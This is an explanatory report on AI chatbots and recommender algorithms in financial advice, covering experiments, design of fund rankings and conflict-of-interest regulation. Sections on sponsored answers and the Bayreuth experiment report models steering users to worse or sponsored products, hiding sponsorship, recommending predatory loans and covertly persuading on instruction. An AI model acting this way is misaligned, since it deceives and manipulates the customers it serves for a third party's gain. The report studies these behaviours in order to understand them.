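The advice would improve on what most respondents were doing. Many respondents of every age had saved very little, but nearly everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 by age 30. Nearly everyone in the simulation also owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and the proportion they held in shares fell as they aged past 45, much as it does in a target-date fund.

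These gains assume that people follow the advice, including the harder part, saving more. Choukhmane and colleagues measured the advice but not whether people follow it, and the German households offered unbiased advice mostly ignored it.

The advice was weaker on details. GPT-5.2 relied on round numbers and fixed withdrawal rules. Under its advice, people who had lost their jobs cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it, and retired people spent too little. It also let the mix of shares and bonds drift. If someone starts with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and shares earn 7% a year and bonds 3%, shares make up 76% of the portfolio after 20 years without rebalancing. That is a lot of risk for someone who wanted 60% and is now 20 years older. A more detailed question written by the researchers led to steadier spending but no more rebalancing. Google's Gemini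 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

### Does the advice fit the person?

The advice people get depends on how they ask. In the simulation, average wealth at 60 was about 5% higher using only men's questions than using only women's. The gaps between people with high and low financial literacy, and between those who had and hadn't used AI for financial guidance, were similar in size.

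Choukhmane and colleagues tested why men and women got different advice by taking questions that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly adding a label such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in recommended share funds came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third came from the label alone, which changed the advice even when the questions were otherwise identical. Labels for race made almost no difference.

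Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models to build portfolios for 64 investor profiles and found no gender discrimination. The profiles varied risk appetite separately from gender, so the models may have had less need to infer one from the other. The portfolios were generally suitable, though some models favoured the investor's home country, a common human bias. Their past returns matched those of professionally managed portfolios, but this is weak evidence of skill because the models probably learned from text written after many of those returns had happened.

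Advice can suit a client's appetite for risk and still ignore the rest of their life. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other traits varied almost independently, and had four OpenAI models divide each client's money among 20 investment products. They then fitted statistical models that predict the recommended portfolio from the client's traits, and measured how much each trait contributed to the prediction. Their index of concentration is the sum of the squared contributions:

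concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

In most of the models, the client's own description of their risk tolerance supplied between 57% and 88% of the predictive weight. Income hardly mattered, while age and the length of the investment mattered somewhat more. GPT-5.4, the most capable model in the test, spread the weight more evenly. Ross and Lo report a concentration index of 0.78 for the share allocations of GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models. The index would be 0.10 if ten traits contributed 10% each, and 0.78 if risk tolerance contributed 88% and two other traits 6% each.

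A 63-year-old about to retire who calls himself an aggressive investor could therefore get much the same portfolio as an aggressive 30-year-old. Letting the models search the web made the portfolios more diversified, but in the three GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike. Ross and Lo didn't test human advisers. The Canadian advisers' one-size-fits-all portfolios suggest that humans may do no better.

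Chatbots seem to do better at recognising fraud. Powdthavee ran 3,360 conversations in which seven models advised on investments ranging from index funds to scams, and asked 1,201 people to play the same role. No model endorsed a fraudulent investment in its first answer, whereas people did so 13% to 14% of the time. But the models also endorsed the safest investments, which included an S&P 500 index fund, only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people. One older model, GPT-4o mini, also dropped many of its fraud warnings when the investor pushed back.

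### Two funds, one always better

In these tests, no company paid to have a product recommended. Greubel and colleagues ran an online experiment with 3,700 participants in April and May 2026 to see what happens when the chatbot favours a fund.

An investor in the experiment received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1 at the end. They first chose a fixed amount, x, between 15 and 100 units, to put into an index fund every period. The rest went into a savings account without interest. The index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% in each period and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. The investor then picked one of two providers whose funds tracked that same index:

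- Provider A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value.
- Provider B charged 6 units on each purchase and 3% of the final value.

Write β for the charge on each purchase, α for the percentage taken at the end, and G for the combined effect of the index's rises and falls. The investor ends up with:

final value = (x − β) × (1 − α) × G

G is the same for both providers because they track the same index. So whichever provider has the higher (x − β)(1 − α) pays more whether the index soars or crashes, and the other is a dominated fund. Provider A is better when

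(x − 2) × 0.91 > (x − 6) × 0.97

which simplifies to 4 > 0.06x, or x < 66.7. In general, the threshold is [β_B(1 − α_B) − β_A(1 − α_A)] ÷ (α_A − α_B).

| Amount invested per period | Provider A: (x − 2) × 0.91 | Provider B: (x − 6) × 0.97 | Better provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34.58 | 32.98 | A |
| 66 | 58.24 | 58.20 | A |
| 67 | 59.15 | 59.17 | B |
| 100 | 89.18 | 91.18 | B |

Real fund buyers face a similar problem when one platform charges for each trade and another takes a percentage of the money.

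Some investors chose without advice. Others had to send at least one message to an adviser, either a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or another participant. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser to promote provider A or provider B. The chatbot knew both sets of fees and the amount being invested, and its instructions contained no sales tactics. When asked neutrally, GPT-5 mini picked the better provider in 99% of 1,000 trials, so when it promoted the worse one, it was following its instructions, not miscalculating.

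Human advisers earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose the provider they were promoting. In one version of the chatbot test, the researchers presented the chatbot as the investor's bank's and gave the bonus to another participant who played the bank. These are the percentages of investors who picked the better provider:

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better provider | Adviser promoted the worse provider |
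|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90% | 35% |
| Participant without professional experience | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% of investors chose correctly. The same chatbot raised that share by 24 percentage points or lowered it by 29, depending on one instruction. Human advisers moved people in the same directions, but those without professional experience moved them less than the chatbot did. The comparison with professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to one. The chatbot's larger effect was marginally significant when both promoted the better provider and not significant when both promoted the worse one.

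Investors didn't seem to notice that they had received bad advice. They rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

The 64% is an average of two very different groups. Without advice, 88% of people who invested 67 units or more correctly chose provider B. Among those who invested less, for whom the other provider was better, only 28% chose correctly, much worse than chance. Many participants probably just picked the lower percentage fee, a sensible habit with real funds that was right here for larger investments but wrong for smaller ones. A chatbot promoting the better provider raised the share of smaller investors choosing correctly from 28% to between 74% and 86%. One promoting the worse provider cut the share of larger investors choosing correctly from 88% to 48%.

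The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) interprets the drop in the high group as a sign that AI can talk financially capable people out of good choices. That group did score somewhat higher on financial literacy, but some of its members may have been right only because they used the shortcut, and people who use a shortcut are easier to talk out of their choice than people who have done the calculations.

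### Why did the chatbot steer people better than human advisers did?

Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation of the gap. Investors sent about as many messages to the chatbot as to human advisers, usually just one. The chatbot mentioned fees in 91% of conversations, compared with 81% for human advisers, and wrote longer, more analytical answers. But neither the type of argument nor the style of language explained the gap.

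The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the adviser was human. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and human advisers 4.7. Investors were 6.6 percentage points more likely to choose the promoted provider for each extra rating point, so the difference in ratings corresponds to about 10 percentage points of the chatbot's 12-point lead over human advisers. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but when the researchers also allowed for style, it grew to 6 percentage points and became significant again.

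A rival model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results, so GPT-5 mini's ratings are less likely to reflect a simple bias towards its own writing. But "more persuasive" restates the finding more than it explains it. The investors also knew whether they were talking to a machine, so some may have trusted the chatbot because they assumed it was objective or good at arithmetic.

The German savings bank experiment is evidence against that assumption, because a banker's involvement made customers more willing to follow the same advice. In Bayreuth, the human advisers had to write their own arguments. What the chatbot wrote therefore probably mattered more than the fact that it was a chatbot.

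### A few pence at stake

Bad choices cost participants very little. For someone investing 100 units per period, provider B's advantage is 91.18 − 89.18 = 2 units before growth. The growth factor, G, averages about 11.1 over the six periods, so picking provider A cost about 22 units, or 6 pence. Even for someone who invested the minimum of 15 units, a wrong choice cost about 9 pence on average, while an adviser stood to gain £2.50 from the same choice.

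People with six pence at stake have little reason to check what an adviser tells them, and might be more careful with their retirement savings. They would also have more time and other sources to check, such as a fee comparison site or a second chatbot. But real fund fees look just as trivial when people buy, and most participants in the experiment by Choi and colleagues overpaid too.

Participants in the experiment also made only one choice, between imaginary funds, so they could not learn from a mistake. Real fund investors rarely can either, but they do hear about scandals and may come to distrust a bank's chatbot. Much stronger models than GPT-5 mini now exist, and they may be more persuasive.

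### Sponsored answers

A company that wanted its chatbot to favour a product could write that into the instructions the chatbot receives before each conversation, which users don't normally see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how far 23 models follow such an instruction. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant whose instructions encouraged but didn't require it to favour sponsoring airlines. It had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

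Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Among well-known models, the rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). Their recommendations varied more consistently with the customer's wealth than with the size of the commission. When told to serve only the customer, most models recommended the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 often still did so more than 90% of the time.

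When customers asked for a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. They almost never lied about flights, but when they brought up the alternative, they hid its sponsorship 65% of the time on average. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsor's predatory loans 71% of the time. All these models are about a year old, and newer versions may behave differently.

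Wu and colleagues measured what models recommend but not how customers respond. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so a reader who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

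| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search results with sponsored books on top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, in neutral words | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 41% | 10% |

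(Readers who noticed no promotion count as 0% accurate.)

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no clear difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade people did. Its most effective tactics were adding warnings to its descriptions of the other books and describing them without enthusiasm. A chatbot selling funds could do the same without saying anything false, since every fund has risks. It could warn that an index fund will fall with the market, give no such warning about the sponsor's fund, and leave out both funds' fees.

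Books are a matter of taste, so nobody can say that the readers ended up with worse ones. They were about equally likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar, whichever way the shop had promoted it. The Bayreuth experiment can show whether people chose the worse option, because one of its two providers always paid less.

### Would a warning help?

In the Bayreuth experiment, telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no measurable difference. Greubel and colleagues had expected the disclosure to make investors more sceptical. Investors learned only that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, not how large the bonus was or which provider would trigger it, so those who distrusted the chatbot still didn't know which way to adjust their choice. Clients of British platforms usually could tell, because an own-brand fund's name revealed the conflict of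 interest.

Knowing which products are sponsored doesn't seem to be enough to stop people choosing them either. In the bookshop, the share of people who picked a sponsored book was 6 percentage points lower with the labels and warning, with a margin of error of about 7. The labels may have helped a little, but a majority still picked a sponsored book.

Disclosing a chatbot's instructions did weaken its influence in an experiment about politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated left this almost unchanged, at 13.1 points, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions,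 including the side it would take and the order to hide its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

The most detailed disclosure was the one that worked, although the study can't show which part of it mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such notices and that the notices' honesty depends on the company that writes them. No study has yet tested showing fund buyers the instructions given to their bank's chatbot. A notice saying "This assistant has been told to recommend provider A" would be much harder to ignore than one saying that the bank may benefit.

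Users can also protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments on twelve models and found that an instruction of roughly twenty words from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in every one. It did not protect users from harmful products such as predatory loans. A fund buyer could similarly ask for a table of what each fund would be worth after all fees, for the amount they plan to invest. A table of the fees alone wouldn't have been enough in the Bayreuth experiment, where each provider looked cheaper on one fee. Users would also have to suspect a problem before they thought to ask.

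### What AI companies now allow

The big chatbots now carry ads, but mostly next to their answers. According to a comparison of company documents in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show ads below its responses on its Free and Go plans. Microsoft sells ads in its Copilot assistant and Google in its AI search. Perplexity shows products that users can buy but describes them as unsponsored, and Meta doesn't disclose whether companies can pay for a place in its assistant's chats.

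ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). OpenAI matches ads to what the user seems to want from the conversation and, if the user allows personalised ads, to signals from their wider use of ChatGPT, as its *Create ads for ChatGPT* explains. A broker would therefore like to reach somebody who asks how to invest for retirement. OpenAI opened its ads more widely to financial companies in May 2026, as Marketing Brew reported in *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, and by August was approving them individually after manual review, according to Search Engine Journal.

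OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, allow approved American advertisers to promote brokerages, investing services and financial planning. They ban ads for alternative investments such as bullion, and for any product that promises guaranteed returns. OpenAI doesn't place ads in conversations about serious financial hardship, and an ad mustn't look like part of ChatGPT's own answer. Outside the US, financial ads need OpenAI's specific approval.

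An ad below an answer probably steers people much less than the answer could. In the bookshop experiment, showing sponsored books first raised their share of choices only slightly above chance. OpenAI's ad policies apply to ads in ChatGPT, but a bank or fund platform can build its own assistant on a commercial model, much as the Bayreuth researchers did with GPT-5 mini. Bank of America's assistant, Erica, had served nearly 50 million people by August 2025, according to the bank. Erica gives prewritten answers, so it can't write a sales pitch for each customer. If a bank switched to a generative model, its assistant could do so, and customers couldn't see the instructions it was given.

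## Can a recommender be designed to serve investors?

A bank sets its chatbot's objective when it writes its instructions, just as the designers of a ranked list set the list's objective when they choose a scoring formula. A platform that wants to serve investors has to choose the right objective and allow for how fund managers and customers will respond to it.

### Five objectives, five lists

Suppose a platform sells five funds and has these estimates for one cautious customer:

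| Fund | Clicks per 1,000 views | Purchases per 1,000 views | Platform's income per purchase | Forecast return after fees | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 80 | 6 | $20 | 5% | 30% |
| Large-company index | 30 | 12 | $5 | 6% | 16% |
| Own-brand mixed | 25 | 8 | $60 | 4% | 10% |
| Small-company | 20 | 4 | $20 | 7% | 22% |
| Short-term bond | 10 | 5 | $10 | 3% | 4% |

Software ranks the technology fund first if it maximises clicks and the index fund first if it maximises purchases. If it maximises income, it ranks the platform's own fund first, because that fund earns the platform $480 per 1,000 views, against $120 for the next best. The small-company fund has the highest forecast return. The platform could judge fit with risk tolerance using the robo-advisers' formula, expected return − (A ÷ 2) × variance. The bond fund scores highest for a cautious customer with A = 8,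 at 3% − 4 × 0.04² = 2.4%. A customer more willing to take risk, with A = 2, would get the index fund.

Platforms can also combine profit with user preferences. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) describes a simulated system that recommends the most profitable items among those it expects the user to like. If it sets that bar too low, users reject the recommendations and profit falls, so even a seller who cares only about profit has some reason to please customers. This protects fund buyers less because they rarely find out that they chose badly. In the economic model in *Inflated Recommendations* (2025), a profit-seeking firm may recommend products to people who would be better off without them, and banning such recommendations can help consumers or harm them.

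### A rule that restrains fund managers

The objective also affects what managers do with the money. Chinese funds near the top of the apps' rankings took more risk, and Feng, He and Wei (2025), in *Mitigating Moral Hazard in Delegated Investment through Recommendation Algorithms*, ask whether a different rule could do the opposite. Their model has four steps:

1. The platform publishes its rule for recommending a fund.
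2. The fund's manager chooses x, the share of the fund to put in a risky asset, and keeps the rest in a safe one. Nobody else sees x, and it doesn't change.
3. The fund earns its first return. The platform looks at that return and at each user's risk aversion, and recommends the fund to some users.
4. Those users decide whether to invest, and earn the fund's second return.

The manager receives a fixed fee and a share of any gains but doesn't share the losses. Users don't know their own risk aversion and see a fund only if the platform recommends it. In simplified form, the manager expects to earn:

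(fixed fee + x × expected share of gains when x = 1) × average number of users who invest

If the number of users doesn't depend on x, the manager earns most by putting everything in the risky asset.

### When a high return is a warning sign

Suppose the risky asset either gains 40% or loses 20%, with equal probability, and the safe asset earns nothing. The platform wants the manager to put half the fund in the risky asset, so that the fund gains 20% or loses 10%. This fund suits 600 of the platform's 1,000 users. Each investor puts in $10,000, and the manager collects 0.5% of that plus a tenth of any gain. The manager earns an average of $150 per investor with half the fund in the risky asset, and $250 with the whole fund in it.

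| Rule | Users who see the fund after −20% | After −10% | After +20% | After +40% | Manager's income, half at risk | Manager's income, all at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number every time | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | $90,000 | $150,000 |
| Rises with the return | 0 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | $56,250 | $125,000 |
| Only after returns a half-risky fund can earn | 0 | 600 | 600 | 0 | $90,000 | $0 |

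A fund with half its money in the risky asset can't gain 40%, so a manager whose fund does must have taken too much risk. Under the last rule, the fund with the best return gets no recommendations, and the manager earns most by keeping half the money in the risky asset. Real returns are seldom conclusive, but a very high one is still a reason to suspect too much risk. When Feng and colleagues let returns take any value within a range, the best rule gave a fund fewer recommendations as its past return rose, and none at the extremes.

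They go further and argue that if recommendations never fall as returns rise, the manager will always put everything in the risky asset, but this is too strong. Suppose the platform shows the fund to 600 users unless it has lost more than 10%. The manager then expects $90,000 with half the fund at risk and $75,000 with all of it, because taking full risk loses the recommendations half the time. But if the risky asset fell only three times in ten, full risk would pay better, at $138,600 against $114,000. Withdrawing recommendations after big losses can therefore be enough to discourage full risk when such losses are common, but when they are rare the platform also has to recommend the fund less after big gains.

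### What the rule costs investors

The platform cannot always infer from a fund's return how much risk the manager took. In a variant of the example, the risky asset stays flat 75% of the time, gains 40% in 20% of cases and loses 20% in the other 5%. In a flat year, the fund earns zero whatever the manager put at risk. A manager who puts everything at risk gets recommendations only after flat years, and expects 75% × $130 = $97.50 for each user on the platform's list. Putting only half at risk brings in $90, so the rule in the last row of the table no longer works.

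The platform can remove the manager's reason to take extra risk by showing the fund to 480 users after a flat year and 640 after a gain of 20% or a loss of 10%. The manager then expects $46,800 with or without the extra risk. But the fund suits 600 users. After a flat year, 120 people who should see it don't, and after either of the other returns, 40 of the more risk-averse users are shown a fund that is too risky for them. Feng and colleagues call this loss an "information rent", because investors bear it to make up for what only the manager knows.

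A higher fixed fee makes the manager easier to restrain, since losing customers then costs more. If the fee were 1% in this example, the manager would earn $140 by sticking to half and $135 otherwise, and the platform could recommend the fund to exactly the right 600 people. In the model, investors' welfare rises with the fixed fee until the fee is high enough to restrain the manager. Beyond that point, welfare falls because a higher fee only costs investors more.

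Feng and colleagues also simulate what happens without the rule. Managers put everything in the risky asset when investors know nothing, and 92% when investors can see past returns, compared with 52% when the platform uses the best rule. Even expert investors who know their own risk tolerance don't restrain the manager in the simulation. Each buys whenever the fund suits them, so none will turn down a fund that is probably fine just to punish the manager. A platform can commit to turning it down on behalf of all investors. Public rankings weaken the platform's ability to restrain managers, because users can find the fund there and buy it without a recommendation.

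The result depends on the platform wanting investors to do well. Feng and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that American robo-advisers have a fiduciary duty and that platforms paid by their users gain from keeping them happy. They give Ant as an example, but Chinese platforms can also earn money from revenue sharing. They acknowledge that a platform that sided with fund managers could use the same power against investors, and that real algorithms may not be transparent enough for the threat to work. The model also has only one fund, so it doesn't show how a platform should choose among thousands.

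### Could customers choose the better algorithm?

If platforms won't choose the investor's objective, regulators could require them to offer several algorithms and let customers decide. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people can tell a good one from a bad one. The 298 participants chose among lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with various probabilities. Schleef first measured each person's risk aversion and then used it to build two personalised algorithms:

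- One ranked the lotteries by how much the participant should value them.
- The other, which stood for a platform's interests, also favoured lotteries with low average payouts, since these cost the platform less.

Each participant made ten choices with each algorithm, in random order, from lists of ten lotteries. The screen named the algorithms only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". With the platform's algorithm, people chose lotteries worth $0.72 (about 13%) less on average. They also chose from further down the list, so it seems many noticed that its top suggestions were worse.

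Participants then received $1, which they could spend to raise their chance of getting a particular algorithm for ten more choices. The chance started at 50%, and each extra percentage point cost 2 cents. On average, people paid 13 cents towards the better algorithm, and those who stood to gain $1 more from it paid only about 15 cents more. Schleef concludes that people underestimate the benefit of a better algorithm.

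The price makes that conclusion doubtful. Only one of the last ten choices counted for payment, so spending the whole dollar raised the average participant's expected winnings by half of $0.72, or 36 cents. Most people would have been better off keeping the money. Which algorithm people paid for is more informative. Of the 238 people who paid anything, 88 paid to get the platform's algorithm, even though they had just used both algorithms. Fund investors would find the choice harder still, because participants could see each lottery's odds on the screen, while investors aren't shown a fund's odds.

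### Should software cater to people's biases or correct them?

The designer of an algorithm meant to serve customers still has to decide which of their preferences it should follow. Many people are loss-averse, meaning that losses hurt them more than equal gains please them. Suppose an investment of $10,000 has an even chance of gaining $1,000 or losing $600. It gains $200 on average, but someone who feels losses twice as strongly values it at (1,000 − 2 × 600) ÷ 2 = −100 and would rather not invest. Software that follows this preference would recommend cash, while software that corrects the bias would recommend the investment. The correction could backfire if the person panics and sells after the first loss.

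Researchers at Peking and Fudan universities are testing the two approaches on users of a bank's app, in a trial registered as *Robo-Advising* (it shares its name with the review of robo-advisers). Users report their current investments and answer questions about their preferences. The researchers then assign them at random to one of four groups:

- No recommendation.
- The best portfolio for the user's own preferences, biases included.
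- The best portfolio after removing the user's loss aversion.
- The best portfolio after removing the user's mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently depending on which mental "pot" it is in.

About 8,000 people were due to take part by May 2026, and the researchers haven't published results. The main measure is which portfolio users call most appropriate at the end, so the trial will show which advice persuades people but not which makes them richer. The 2023 plan for *Robo-Advising* was more ambitious, and included 2 million users and a record of how they moved their real money.

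In 2018 a financial firm stopped showing its advisers which of their clients' holdings were in profit or loss. Clients who relied heavily on advice then became significantly less prone to the bias of selling winners and keeping losers, according to *Financial Advisors and Investors' Bias* (Andries, Bonelli and Sraer, 2025). Explaining the advice seems to work less well. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) found that when a French robo-adviser showed randomly chosen users why it had given them their risk score, they were no more likely to accept its recommendation.

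Either approach requires knowing what people want, and questionnaires are an unreliable way to find out. In a trial with 10,000 clients of a Chinese robo-adviser, *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (2026) found that changing the order of the possible answers changed clients' risk scores and what they bought.

Inferring preferences from behaviour has problems too. In *Conv-FinRe*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) had ten people choose among ten American shares in a simulation and estimated from their choices how much each disliked risk. They then scored language models on how well they ranked the shares for those estimated preferences and on how often they put the person's actual choice first. Llama 3.3 did best on the first measure, with 0.97 (random ranking scores 0.73), but put the chosen share first only 36% of the time. XuanYuan, a model trained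 on financial text, scored 0.92 and 54%. Wang and colleagues see this as a conflict between giving good advice and imitating the investor. But they judged each share by its previous seven days, so their measure of good advice comes close to rewarding models for recommending whatever did best the week before.

### How could an outsider audit a recommender?

An auditor can test a platform without its help by inventing customers, as Ross and Lo did for chatbots, and recording which funds each one is shown. This can catch a platform that recommends an index fund charging 0.6% when it also sells one that tracks the same index for 0.1%. Subtler bias is harder to find. Schleef describes simulations by Reimers and Waldfogel in which checking whether a platform's own products rank above similar ones did not reliably show whether the platform was biased.

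To find out whether customers end up better off, an auditor needs five kinds of record for each customer:

- The recommendations the customer saw, with dates.
- Every purchase, sale and holding.
- All fees, including those inside the funds.
- What the platform earned from each fund.
- The customer's risk tolerance and goals.

No public dataset has all of these. Unno and colleagues know of only one that combines real customers' trades with prices, FAR-Trans, and it doesn't show which recommendations those customers saw. The FCA could require British platforms to hand over their payment records, but outside researchers can't. Zhu and colleagues could estimate the effect of a list partly because it had a known cutoff, which a personalised list lacks.

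The most reliable audit would be an experiment. The platform would replace its recommendations with a few low-fee index funds for a random group of customers, and the auditor would compare the two groups' whole accounts after all fees, adjusted for risk. If individual returns have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting a difference of half a percentage point a year takes about 14,000 customers in each group. Tencent has run tests on 10 million customers. But if most customers buy the same five funds, the experiment in effect tests those five funds, however many accounts it covers. Judging returns fairly would take many lists of recommended funds and several years, whereas differences in fees and risk would show up within weeks.

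## Do the rules on conflicts of interest protect investors?

A platform that would lose income by redesigning its recommender has little reason to do so unless the law requires it. Lawmakers have four main remedies. Three change elements of Inderst and Ottaviani's model, in which an adviser weighs an extra commission against the penalty for selling a client the wrong product. Disclosure should make clients warier of the advice, a duty of care raises the penalty, and a ban on commission removes the incentive to risk it. The fourth, a rule for algorithms, would limit what a firm can put into its ranking formula.

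### Telling clients about the conflict

American brokers and investment advisers must give retail clients a short summary of their services, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary record. In the EU, fund buyers get a standard document on risks and costs. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament approved changes that should make this document clearer, according to *Plenary round-up* (2026) from EPRS, the Parliament's research service. *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement from Renew Europe, the liberal group whose member led the negotiations, describes a new "Product at a glance" section in simpler language.

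Disclosure documents help only people who read them and can act on them. Most participants in Choi and colleagues' experiment still overpaid after the experimenters made the fees prominent. A conflict of interest is harder to allow for than a fee, because the client has to guess how much it has biased the advice. Clients of British platforms made this allowance for own-brand funds, but a notice about the bank's interest made no measurable difference in the Bayreuth chatbot experiment.

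Disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins, with advice from someone who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. Those who had to disclose this inflated their suggestions more than those who did not. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and did worse than those who did not know. An adviser who expects clients to discount a suggestion has a reason to exaggerate, and may also feel less guilty about it once the client has been warned. The stakes were small, and real advisers risk fines and lost business, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

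Clients can make better use of a cost figure. According to ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, a second EU proposal, a directive, would have made firms show more clearly in their annual statements how all costs together reduce the client's net return. The Parliament rejected the directive on the same day it approved the new fund document.

### A duty to put the client first

American law holds investment advisers and brokers to different standards. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, advisers, including robo-advisers, have a fiduciary duty that lasts as long as the relationship with the client. They don't have to remove a conflict of interest if they disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. So even the stricter standard relies partly on disclosure, as the SEC's case against Schwab illustrates.

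Since June 2020 brokers have had to follow an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest. A broker who recommends an investment to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest and not put the broker's own interest first. The rule has four parts:

- **Disclosure.** The broker must tell the customer the important facts about fees and conflicts.
- **Care.** The broker must understand the product, consider its cost and reasonable alternatives, and have good grounds to think that it is in this customer's best interest.
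- **Conflicts.** The firm must reduce the incentives that could lead its staff to put their own interests first. It must also abolish sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited time.
- **Compliance.** The firm must have written procedures for all of this.

The ban on contests and quotas targets the kind of bonus that offsets the effect of heavier penalties in Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani's model. But a fund can still pay a higher commission than its rival. The duty applies only when the broker makes the recommendation, so a broker who hasn't agreed to monitor the account needn't tell the customer if the fund later becomes a bad choice. State securities regulators examined brokers in 2021 and found that many firms selling complex, expensive products still relied on sales incentives and seldom discussed cheaper alternatives with customers.

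Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, covers more than advice. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, to offer products that meet their needs at fair value, and to communicate in a way that lets customers make informed decisions (Mills, 2026, *The Mills Review*). A platform could therefore breach it with a ranking or a best-buy list, even without giving anyone personal advice. In the complaint about the Woodford fund, the ombudsman asked whether the platform's statements were clear and its opinion genuine. In a complaint about a list published today, the ombudsman would probably also have to consider whether the platform had tried to deliver good outcomes. Three years is too short to judge the Duty by customers' returns.

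### The Labor Department's rule for retirement savings

A further American law, from 1974, makes anyone who gives paid investment advice on retirement savings a fiduciary. The Labor Department decides what counts as advice. Its five-part test, from 1975, requires among other things that the adviser give advice regularly and that both sides expect it to be a primary basis for the client's decisions. A broker who meets someone once and recommends moving a lifetime's savings out of a workplace plan can easily fall outside that definition.

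In 2016 the US Department of Labor widened its definition of a fiduciary to cover more of the people who advise on retirement savings. Brokers could still earn commission on retirement accounts, but for many products they had to sign a contract, enforceable in court, promising to act in the client's best interest. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers had estimated in 2015 that conflicted advice cost savers about $17 billion a year, by applying a loss of one percentage point to $1.7 trillion of savings. Reuter's estimate of 0.18% to 0.40% for funds sold by brokers would reduce the total to between $3 billion and $7 billion. That is still a large sum, but the rule's compliance costs matter more when set against it.

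A federal appeals court struck down the rule in March 2018, finding that the department had exceeded its powers. The department tried again in April 2024 with a rule that would have covered many one-off recommendations. Two federal courts in Texas suspended it that July, before it took effect, and the department dropped its appeal in November 2025. The 1975 test stayed in use throughout.

### What stricter duties did to annuity sales

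The best evidence on these duties comes from variable annuities, which are insurance products that people buy for retirement and that invest their money in a menu of funds. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022), Egan, Ge and Tang found that insurers typically paid brokers more for selling annuities with higher expenses and worse menus, and that sales were about five times as sensitive to the brokers' financial interests as to the investors'.

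After the Labor Department proposed its wider definition, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%, and insurers made cheaper ones more widely available. Avoiding an expensive annuity helps a buyer only if they do something better with the money, so Egan and colleagues used an economic model to estimate the overall effect. They concluded that investors were better off on the whole, although some gained more than others. The rule never fully took effect, because the court struck it down first. Firms seem to have changed what they sold because they expected the rule to take effect.

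Judges in some American states, but not others, have held that brokers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi used this difference to study sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out some years after purchase. They compared sales in nearby places on opposite sides of state borders. Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty everywhere, so their sales helped to show what brokers' sales would have looked like without the difference in law.

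The duty raised the risk-adjusted returns of the annuities that brokers sold by 0.25 percentage points a year. A saver who invests $100,000 for 20 years ends up with about $12,400 more at 5% a year than at 4.75%.

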